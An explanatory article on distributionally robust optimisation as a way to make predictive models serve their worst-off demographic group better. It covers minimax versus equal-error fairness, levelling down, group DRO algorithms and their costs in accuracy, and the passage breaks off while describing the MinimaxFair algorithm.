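# Distributionally robust optimisation for fairer predictive models, and what it costs in accuracy

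## Why models trained on the average person serve some groups worse

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training predictive models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a patient will survive a hospital stay or which word a speaker has just said. Training usually minimises a model's average error over everyone in the data. DRO instead considers a set of populations the model might plausibly be used on, and minimises the error on whichever has the highest. To make models fairer, researchers define these populations as demographic groups, such as men and women or speakers of different dialects, so that training concentrates on the group the model serves worst. This can make the model less accurate for other people. How much accuracy they lose, and whether the worst-served group benefits at all, depends largely on why the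 model served that group badly.

### Training a predictive model

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person, called features, to guess something unknown, called the label. In a credit model, the features might include income and the number of missed payments, and the label is whether the applicant later defaulted. Training uses past cases that include both. A loss function, often the squared difference between the guess and the recorded label, gives worse guesses a higher score.

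The quantity a developer would like to minimise is the risk, meaning the expected loss over the whole population that the model will serve. Nobody can compute it, because that would take data on every person in the population, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out. Developers use the average loss on the examples they have:

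$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and label of example $i$, $f$ is the model and $L$ is the loss. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a family of candidate models, the one that makes this average smallest. Most ordinary training is a version of ERM. For a neural network, an algorithm does this in small, repeated steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which describes how the average loss would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. It then adjusts all of those numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

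A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it matches its training examples very closely, including their accidental patterns, and then does badly on new people. Techniques that restrain overfitting are called regularisation, and include penalising large coefficients and stopping training early. Because error on the training examples can be far lower than error on new people, developers split their data. They fit the model on training data, compare settings on validation data, and measure the result once on test data not used in either step. For example, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used half of a set of intensive-care records for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing.

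Accuracy and log loss are two of the four performance measures that recur in this field. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. A useless model can have high accuracy. If one patient in ten dies, for example, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate. Log loss, which applies to models that output probabilities, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave a probability of 0.1.

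The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) defines it as the probability that a person who had the event received a higher estimate than a person who did not. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a model with no predictive ability gives 0.5. Calibration measures how well the predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. Among applicants to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% default. A model can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if all its probabilities are too high.

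### Averages and groups

Developers can calculate any of these measures for one group at a time. Group risk is the expected loss of a model on the members of one group, and worst-group risk is the highest group risk among the groups under consideration. The performance gap is the difference between the best-served and the worst-served group on a stated measure. The risk for the whole population is an average of the group risks, weighted by each group's share:

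$$R(f) = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g(f)$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $R_g(f)$ its risk.

Suppose a model errs on 5% of a group that makes up 90% of the population and on 25% of everyone else. The average error is 7%, which may look respectable despite the 20-point gap between the groups. Training to minimise the average also favours the large group, because cutting its error by one point lowers the average as much as cutting the small group's error by nine points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of pupils' answers, notes that under empirical risk minimisation (ERM) each group contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share of the sample. Pupils who are still learning English, especially high-scoring ones, therefore contribute very little to the scoring model.

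In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call the combination of low average risk and high worst-group risk "representation disparity" and show that it can grow. In their simulation, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and people leave the service in proportion to the errors they experience. By chance, one group ends up with slightly fewer examples, so the next round of ERM favours the other. After 500 rounds of retraining, the first group has almost disappeared from the data.

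Larger models and datasets do not reliably remove such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of accented English. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap in word error rate (roughly, the share of words a system gets wrong) ranged from 9 points between Standard Southern British and Irish English to 26 points between Mainstream US and Vietnamese English. The gap narrowed significantly over those years on only two of the eight sets.

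### Where gaps come from

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, distinguish two problems. A model may do worse for a group than the best possible model would, or even the best possible model may do worse for that group than for others. Training can fix only the first problem. Chen and colleagues had earlier made a related split into noise, bias and variance.

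The most familiar cause is that a group makes up a small share of the training data. African American English accounts for between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models, according to figures cited in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), and speech recognisers often rely on such models. But a small share does harm only if the group needs something that the majority's examples do not supply. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by fine-tuning models (continuing to train existing ones) on datasets of fixed size in which one group's share ran from 0 to 100%. A model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A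 skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none of them. Their explanation is that a group's share matters when the original model's internal representations of the groups are very different. Neither the group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial performance on the group consistently predicted which groups would benefit from more examples.

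Sometimes one model cannot fit two groups whose patterns differ. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. A model fitted only to non-white workers improves on guessing the average income for everybody by roughly ten times as much as a model fitted only to white workers does. The best shared model in the paper guarantees both groups at least 57% of the improvement that their own models would bring. Another shared model gives non-white workers 82% of theirs but leaves white workers worse off than guessing the average would.

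Having too few examples of a group is a different problem from the group being a small share of the data, although the two often occur together. One per cent of ten million records is 100,000 people, and a model can learn a good deal from them. *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* uses cancer data in which African American patients are less than a tenth of the cohort. It set up 1,600 prediction tasks and kept only the 447 that had at least five African American and five European American patients with each outcome. A model fitted to so few patients follows the quirks of those individuals.

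Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put the effect of sample size into a formula, in which the risk of group $g$ is approximately

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the number of examples from the group, $n_g$, grows. The second shrinks as the whole dataset, $n$, grows, since people in other groups also carry useful information. More data of the same kind does not reduce the last term, $\delta_g$. Chen and colleagues found both patterns when they used US census data to predict whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. The gap between men and women in the false negative rate, the share of high earners whom the model placed below that line, fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

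Such a floor can differ between groups because the recorded features are less informative about some people. The clearest evidence comes from credit scoring. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic records, and found that a widely used score predicted default 7 to 9% less well, by AUC, for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Differences in what the credit files contained, such as records of only a few loans or a few years, explained roughly half of the gap. In medicine, breast tissue obscures part of a frontal chest X-ray, and Petersen and colleagues suggest that this may be why a model trained only on women still detected some chest diseases less well in women than in men. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains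 that predictors that are optimal for every group can still perform unequally. The group served worse need not be a minority, or one that people usually think of as disadvantaged. In the census data, men's incomes were harder to predict than women's.

Finally, the labels may be wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra help. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

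Errors in one group's labels do not always do this much damage. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images in which the researchers marked a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Performance did not fall significantly where a classifier would have struggled to tell the two groups apart, because the other group's correct labels limited the effect of the errors on the shared rule. The mislabelled group did suffer where group membership was easy to detect from the images. If the test labels contain the same systematic error, measured performance will look fine despite the damage.

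### What a different training objective can change

Averaging directly causes the neglect of a small group, so a different objective can address it. A different objective can also help when two groups have different patterns. If the model family is too simple to fit both, the new objective improves predictions for the worse-served group but makes them worse for the other. With a more flexible model, a rule that suits both groups may exist, and the new objective may steer training towards it with little loss of accuracy.

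Reweighting can also make predictions worse. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked, and gave the training and test samples different mixes of ages. Giving more weight to training examples that resembled the test population helped a simple linear model but hurt a more flexible one, probably because the flexible model had already captured the right pattern at every age and the weights only added noise.

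When a group has too few examples, changing the training objective can help only a little. Giving forty patients a large weight adds no new data about their group, and it makes the model more likely to overfit to them. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting and group DRO (the version of DRO for known groups) could help groups under-represented in the training data, though less than a training set with a better mix of people would have.

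Distributionally robust optimisation mostly can't fix weak features or wrong labels. Blattner and Nelson tried reweighting the groups in the loss and training a separate model for each group, but neither meaningfully narrowed the gap in how well they could predict default. Forcing equal performance in such a case tends to mean levelling down, which makes the better-served groups worse off without helping the worst-served. Petersen and colleagues recommend collecting additional or different measurements instead. When labels are wrong, any objective that treats them as the truth will also fit their errors, and one that gives more weight to the affected group may fit those errors more closely. In the health-care case, the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago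 Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

DRO changes the training objective. The developer specifies a collection of populations that the model might be used on, called the uncertainty set, and training tries to minimise the highest expected loss on any of them. The set might contain the training population with one group enlarged, or with a larger proportion of difficult cases. In practice, training usually means repeatedly putting more weight on the groups or examples where the current model does worst and updating the model. A developer who knows which group each person belongs to can build the set from those groups. Hashimoto and colleagues assume no such knowledge, so their set contains every population within a certain distance of the training data. They link the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair arrangement maximises the welfare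 of the worst-off group. A very small set gives nearly the same model as ERM, while a very large one protects against populations the model may never be used on, which usually makes it perform worse for the people it is used on.

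## Helping the worst-off group and equalising errors are different aims

A developer who trains a model for the worst-served group tries to lower the highest group risk. Most methods in fair machine learning are instead designed to equalise error rates across groups. The two aims often lead to similar models, but they conflict once the model cannot be improved for the worst-served group, because the only remaining way to close the gap is to serve the other groups worse.

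Minimax fairness means making the worst-off group's risk as low as possible, whether or not the groups end up equal. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of candidate models and $R_g(f)$ is the group risk, as before, a minimax model is one that achieves

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_g \; R_g(f)$$

Equal-error fairness means making a chosen error rate, covering either all mistakes or only one type, the same in every group. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives (say, patients who have a disease) that the model identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags as positive. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in every group, while equal opportunity requires this only of the true positive rate. Demographic parity concerns decisions instead of errors, and requires the model to give a positive decision to the same share of each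 group.

### No group does better under equal errors

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) showed that a minimax model is at least as good for every group as any equal-error model from the same family. To prove this, let $f^*$ be a minimax model and $m$ its worst-group risk, and let $e$ be any model in the family that gives every group the same risk, $c$.

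1. Every group has risk $c$ under $e$, so the worst-group risk of $e$ is $c$.
2. No model in the family has a lower worst-group risk than $f^*$, so $m \le c$.
3. Under $f^*$, no group's risk is above $m$.

Together these give, for every group $g$,

$$R_g(f^*) \le m \le c = R_g(e)$$

Suppose the minimax model has error rates of 10%, 18% and 20% on three groups. Any equal-error model in the family then has an error rate of at least 20% on each group. Equalising errors therefore raises the best-served group's error rate by at least ten percentage points without lowering the worst-served group's.

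The result holds for any kind of data and any loss, but only if both models come from the same family and are compared on the same measure of risk. A model that is minimax for overall error may well have a higher false positive rate for some group than a model trained to equalise false positives. The proof also assumes that training has found the true minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

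The two aims sometimes coincide. Martinez and colleagues show that if the family contains an equal-risk model that can't be improved for one group without getting worse for another, that model is also minimax. Even without such a model, minimax training tends to narrow gaps, because it prioritises the worst-served group until another group is doing about as badly. When Diana and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, grouped by race, the minimax model nearly equalised the error for three groups and had a slightly lower error for white communities.

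Diana and colleagues compared the two aims on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The task was to predict which of 4,904 people would reoffend within two years. They applied each aim to race and sex groups at the same time, using the same kind of linear classifier. The minimax model's highest group error was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. Under the equal-error model, every group's error was between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the worst-served group's error was at least five percentage points higher than under the minimax model.

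These results were measured on the training data, so they do not show how either model would do on new defendants. The difference is also larger than the proof requires. A developer who could add mistakes to one group at a time could equalise all the minimax model's group errors at about 0.325. A single linear classifier may not allow that, and the algorithm that enforced equality may not have found the best equal-error model, so these limits probably explain part of the extra error.

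A second comparison in the same paper is cleaner, although it does not concern fairness between people. Diana and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul with linear regression, treating the four seasons as groups. The equal-error model differed from the minimax model only in its winter and autumn errors, which rose to the minimax level. Its predictions for spring and summer were no better.

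### Levelling down

Levelling down closes a gap without helping the worst-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can relabel as "high risk" the Black patients whose predictions were least certain. That catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans, which seems worthwhile. Suppose they stop when further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, and a gap remains. A method that must equalise true positive rates will close the rest of the gap by relabelling some white patients as "low risk". The program then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

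Common fairness methods equalise groups by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's, because they search for the most accurate model that meets the equality condition. Changing predictions that were close to a coin toss loses little accuracy, and both groups contain such cases. Raising the worse-served group all the way would mean overturning more confident predictions, which loses more accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that one group gained and the other lost in both. They add that such tests cannot settle whether the losses were necessary for the gains. Standard reports hide the losses because they give only the gap between groups, not each group's own rate.

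They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as a minimum true positive rate, and letting better-served groups stay above it. This is close to minimax fairness, except that a person chooses the minimum.

In image classifiers, fairness methods can lower accuracy even for the worst-served group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested seven such methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The classifiers recognised 13 attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing hat", and the groups were people whom annotators had labelled male or not male. All seven methods lowered worst-group accuracy by between 0.1 and 5 percentage points compared with the same classifier trained without them. The table shows four of the methods, with each figure before and after the method, in percentages averaged over the attributes.

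| Method | Gap in true positive rate | Worst-group true positive rate | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 12.5 → 3.8 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 90.1 → 87.9 |
| Fair Mixup (training on blends of images) | 8.0 → 3.6 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 91.4 → 86.4 |
| Reweighting | 15.2 → 7.7 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| Separate outputs for each group | 15.2 → 9.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 89.5 → 88.9 |

The classifier trained with Fair Mixup now misses more than half of the positive cases in the worst-served group, yet a paper that reported only the first column would count the method as a success. Zietlow and colleagues explain such results by the capacity of large neural networks, which can fit their training images almost perfectly. Every group then has nearly zero training error, so a penalty on the gap between groups has nothing useful to correct. The gap appears on new images, where the network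 generalises less well to one group than to another. A method can still shrink this gap by making the classifier worse in general, since random guessing gives every group the same error rates.

The last two rows are less clear-cut. Reweighting and separate outputs both found more positive cases in the worst-served group, but lost about half a point of accuracy. That may be worthwhile if missing a positive case is the more serious mistake. Zietlow and colleagues prefer to judge by accuracy because a classifier can reach a perfect true positive rate by labelling every image positive. Of the methods they tested, only their own, which adds varied synthetic images to the training data, improved worst-group accuracy, and by just 0.2 points on this test.

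### Why someone might still want equality

The type of mistake can matter more than the number. If a court relies on predictions of reoffending, a false positive can send someone to prison who would not have committed another crime. Two groups can have the same overall error even when one group's errors are mostly false positives and the other's are mostly false negatives, and minimax training on overall error does not correct this difference.

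Minimax training on false positives alone does not work, because a model can get a false positive rate of zero in every group by predicting that nobody will reoffend. Diana and colleagues instead capped every group's false positive rate and minimised overall error under the cap. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Capping the rate at 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and capping it at zero gave 0.44. A tight cap also keeps the gap between groups small, but under a loose cap one group can still have a much higher false positive rate than another.

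A minimax model may also leave a large gap between groups' error rates. Martinez and colleagues construct an example in which one group's outcomes are noisier than the other's. The minimax model does as well as possible for the noisier group and better for the other, so narrowing the gap further only harms the better-served group. Real data can have the same problem. Credit files, for example, contain less information about minority and low-income applicants. A lender whose model errs on 25% of one group and 5% of another satisfies minimax fairness if 25% is the lowest error its data allow for the first group, but applicants in that group may still reasonably object.

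Philosophers disagree about how much weight the complaint deserves. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, even where removing it helps nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of ending unequal access to public housing by abolishing public housing. A strict egalitarian must count this as an improvement in at least one respect, but most egalitarians also value welfare and so can reject the policy overall. Others value equality for its effects, such as less stigma and less conflict between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues believe that deliberately worse service also causes stigma and weakens solidarity, which they count against levelling down.

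The case for equality is stronger when the model allocates something scarce. If a hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, flagging fewer white patients frees places for Black patients. In the imaginary cancer program, worse predictions for one group don't help the other, so an equal-error rule is much harder to defend. Diana and colleagues make a similar point about predicting which children are at risk of abuse. Most of the families are disadvantaged, so raising the error for some of them does not redistribute from rich to poor. Martinez and colleagues would leave the decision to policymakers, who can start from the minimax model and deliberately worsen predictions for better-served groups if they want exact equality. By the dominance result, this is no worse for any group than directly training an equal-error model from the same family.

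### The appeal to Rawls

The usual philosophical argument for minimax fairness comes from John Rawls. Hashimoto and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as a resource that a developer distributes among users, and apply Rawls's difference principle, his rule about the worst-off group. Rawls also argued that such an arrangement is stable, because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. By contrast, the service that Hashimoto and colleagues simulated was unstable under ERM and lost nearly all of one group.

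Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the standard criticisms of Rawls also apply to their argument, and they do not try to answer them. One criticism is extreme risk aversion. Taken literally, Rawls's principle would justify a large loss of accuracy for 99% of users in return for a tiny gain for the remaining 1%. The economist John Harsanyi proposed utilitarianism with diminishing returns as an alternative, in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off but everyone else's gains and losses still count. Developers can soften the principle in a similar way. One version of Diana and colleagues' algorithm minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit, and they point out that raising the limit slightly can sometimes reduce overall error a lot.

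Another criticism is that Rawls's worst-off group is an abstraction and may not match any actual demographic group or individual. This applies quite directly to the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which does not use group labels, so the examples it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. For that reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The objection is weaker when a developer names the groups in advance, but it still applies to people who do badly within a group that does well on average.

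### Lower worst-group risk does not guarantee parity

A model can have the lowest possible worst-group risk and still violate demographic parity. If 30% of one group and 10% of another will default on a loan, a perfect model makes no errors for either group but refuses three times as large a share of the first. A perfect model satisfies equalised odds, but an imperfect model that minimises worst-group risk may not, because groups with the same overall error rate can have different false positive and false negative rates.

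Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, compared several training methods using logistic regression on Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and on COMPAS. On Adult, the gap between groups in positive decisions was 0.17 with ordinary training and 0.18 with the DRO method of Hashimoto and colleagues. The equalised-odds gaps were 0.09 and 0.11 respectively, a difference within the variation between runs. On COMPAS, DRO reduced the equalised-odds gap only from 0.33 to 0.30, while training with an explicit parity constraint and true group labels cut it to 0.04 but lowered accuracy from 68% to 63%. A second DRO method did about as badly on both datasets. Neither DRO method had access to group labels, and the comparison does not include worst-group accuracy, so both may have failed to help the worst-served group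 at all. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about group DRO, which uses known groups.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed methods for incomplete demographic data. In some experiments, better worst-case performance did not improve parity, while in others it also improved measures such as equalised odds. The two aims are easy to confuse, as the survey's own definition of Rawlsian fairness shows. Its formula minimises the variance of utility between groups, so a model that serves every group equally badly satisfies it perfectly.

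How the developer defines the groups seems to explain some of the difference. In a further experiment, Zietlow and colleagues split the CelebA photographs into four groups, by perceived gender and by whether the person had the attribute being predicted. At each step they added synthetic images for whichever group the classifier served worst. With 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gender gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Accuracy among people who have the attribute is the true positive rate, so helping the worst of these four groups reduces the same kinds of error that equalised odds compares.

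### Using DRO to equalise errors

Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, explicitly aim to equalise accuracy between groups. Their method, FairDRO, applies DRO separately within each outcome class, for example once among people who reoffended and once among people who did not. They use it to reduce the largest accuracy gap between groups in each class, averaged over the classes. With two classes, an average gap of zero is the same as equalised odds.

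The method rests on an identity from earlier work on DRO. Take the people in one outcome class, and let $L_g$ be the average loss of group $g$ among them. Let $q_g$ be weights that sum to one and that may differ from equal weights by an amount limited by a setting $\rho$. Then the worst case over the allowed weights is

$$\max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g = \bar{L} + \sqrt{\rho \, \mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the plain average of the group losses and $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ is their variance. Minimising the worst case therefore lowers the average loss and also penalises differences between groups. FairDRO adds up these worst cases over the outcome classes. During training it alternates between updating the model and recomputing the weights from the current group errors.

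The identity holds only because the weights may be negative. Suppose two groups have error rates of 30% and 10% within one class. With $\rho = 1$ the weights are 1 and 0, so training counts only errors on the worse-served group, as minimax training would. With $\rho = 2.25$ they become 1.25 and −0.25. The objective then improves whenever the model makes more mistakes on the better-served group, which rewards levelling down. Diana and colleagues note that similar algorithms for equalising group errors also need negative weights, whereas their minimax algorithm uses only non-negative ones.

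Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO on Adult, COMPAS, a set of face photographs and a set of online comments. In most comparisons, it had smaller gaps between groups at a given accuracy than nine other fairness methods. On the face photographs, however, a method that learns from a previously trained network was competitive and reached higher accuracy. Applying DRO once over all combinations of group and class, instead of separately within each class, gave worse results on every dataset except Adult. The accuracy in these comparisons gives equal weight to every combination of group and class, so it does not measure how much accuracy the model would lose on the actual population. The main results also do not show whether the gaps shrank because the worst-served group did better or only because the others did worse.

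Other researchers combine DRO with parity constraints to keep a model fair when the population changes, or to cope with errors in the recorded group labels. Some methods that use DRO to pursue parity need to know each person's group when making a prediction. FairDRO needs this information only during training, which matters in credit and insurance, where the law may forbid a model to use group labels as inputs.

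## Training for the worst-off group when groups are known

A developer who knows each training example's group can use group DRO to train for the worst-served group. The uncertainty set then consists of all mixtures of the known groups. The developer needs group labels only during training. The trained model predicts from the ordinary features, so it also works for people whose group nobody has recorded.

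### The objective

In general, DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on one person with features $x$ and label $y$ is $\ell$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set. The inner part of the formula is the highest expected loss on any population $Q$ in the set, where "sup", the supremum, is in effect the maximum. The outer part minimises this loss over the possible models.

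To keep implausible populations out of the set, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, fill it with the mixtures of $m$ known groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

$P_g$ is the population of group $g$ and $q_g$ is its share of the mixture. With two groups, men and women, the set contains a population of only women, a population of only men and every mixture of the two. It does not contain a population in which the women differ from the women in the training data.

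The worst mixture always puts all its weight on one group. The expected loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$, an average of the group risks, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If the group risks are 0.05 and 0.25, an even mixture has a risk of 0.15, a mixture with 80% of the second group has 0.21, and the second group alone has 0.25. Therefore

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

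and group DRO has the same objective as minimax fairness. The groups' shares of the training data no longer appear in the formula, so a group that makes up 1% of the data can determine the objective as easily as one that makes up 90%.

### A two-group example

Suppose a model must give everyone the same prediction, $t$. Everyone in group A, which is 90% of the population, has the label 0, and everyone in group B, the other 10%, has the label 1. With squared loss, A's risk is $t^2$ and B's is $(1-t)^2$.

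Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises $0.9t^2 + 0.1(1-t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 0.1$. The risk is then 0.01 for group A and 0.81 for group B, and the population average is 0.09.

Group DRO minimises the larger of $t^2$ and $(1-t)^2$. Raising $t$ lowers B's risk and raises A's, so the larger risk is lowest where the two are equal, at $t = 0.5$. Both groups and the population as a whole then have a risk of 0.25. B's risk has fallen by more than two thirds, while the average risk has nearly tripled. The conflict is unusually sharp because the model has no features that distinguish the groups.

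### The training algorithm

A developer can't simply train on whichever group the model serves worst at the start, because another group may become the worst as the model changes. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, and adjust the weights and the model in turn. One step of their algorithm has four parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with every group equally likely, and draw one training example from it.
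2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how quickly the weights change.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Move the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

The second part is an exponentiated-gradient step. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive, and the higher a group's loss, the more weight it gains relative to the others. The weights change gradually, whereas an earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, an approach Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm's running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%, because computing the losses and gradients takes up most of the time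 in both. In practice they use small batches of examples instead of single ones.

In the two-group example, suppose for simplicity that in each round the developer finds the best $t$ for the current weights exactly, instead of taking a small step towards it. The step size for the weights is 1, and they start at the groups' shares, 0.9 and 0.1. If B's weight is $q$, the weighted loss is $(1-q)t^2 + q(1-t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = q$. The prediction in each round therefore equals B's weight.

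In the first round, $t = 0.1$, so A's weight is multiplied by $e^{0.01}$, giving 0.909, and B's by $e^{0.81}$, giving 0.225. Dividing both by their sum gives B a weight of 0.198. The calculation continues in the table.

| Round | B's weight and the prediction | A's risk | B's risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.039 | 0.643 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.311 | 0.097 | 0.474 | 0.135 |
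| 4 | 0.397 | 0.158 | 0.363 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.200 | 0.305 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 0.474 | 0.224 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weights stop changing when both groups have the same loss, because both weights then grow by the same factor and the rescaling cancels the growth. With more than two groups, some may end up with a lower risk than the worst-off group, and their weights shrink towards zero. The model then does well on those groups only because what it learns from the groups that keep their weight also applies to them.

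The early rounds reduce B's risk with little increase in the average risk. Between the first and second rounds, B's risk falls by 0.167 and the average rises by only 0.010. Between the fifth and sixth, B's risk falls by 0.028 and the average rises by 0.019. A developer might reasonably prefer to stop partway, and the relaxed objective of Diana and colleagues, which caps each group's error, is meant for this.

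### How fast it converges

Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group risk if the loss is convex. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph, plotted against the model's parameters, never passes below the graph. Training therefore cannot get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks do not.

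The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which this averaged model's worst-group risk exceeds the lowest achievable. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le m \sqrt{\frac{a + b \log m}{T}}$$

where $m$ is the number of groups. The constant $a$ depends on upper limits on the size of the parameters and the steepness of the loss, and $b$ depends on an upper limit on the loss itself. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many steps. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm also behaves well on neural networks, but that is an observation from their experiments and not a theorem.

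The proof also assumes that every step draws a new person from the group's true population. Developers usually reuse the same training data many times, and a low worst-group loss on that data may not carry over to new people. Large networks therefore need strong regularisation and often group adjustments, which are constants that raise the training losses of small groups.

Later work has reduced the number of examples needed to guarantee an error below $\epsilon$. With $m$ groups, the bound of Sagawa and colleagues is on the order of $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ examples, partly because drawing groups uniformly at random makes the gradients noisy. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) lowers this to the order of $m \log m / \epsilon^2$, about a tenth as many with ten groups. No algorithm can do much better,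 since the known lower bound is on the order of $m / \epsilon^2$. One of the paper's algorithms draws an example from every group at each step. Another draws a single example and chooses its group with a method for bandit problems, in which a learner must choose among options and sees only the result of the option it chose.

Zhang and colleagues also give a variant for groups of very different sizes, with a tighter guarantee for groups with more data. Another variant minimises the average risk of the $k$ worst-served groups, so a single group with unusually high losses does not dominate training. All these results assume a convex loss, so they are of little help in predicting which algorithm is fastest for a neural network.

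### MinimaxFair and APStar

Diana and colleagues developed MinimaxFair, an algorithm that works much like the calculation in the table. The weights start at the groups' shares. Each round refits the model completely to the weighted data, then increases the weights exponentially with the group errors, using a step size that shrinks over time. When they ran it on the violent-crime data, weight shifted from mostly white communities to mostly Black ones, and the highest group error fell to just under 0.02 while the overall error rose.

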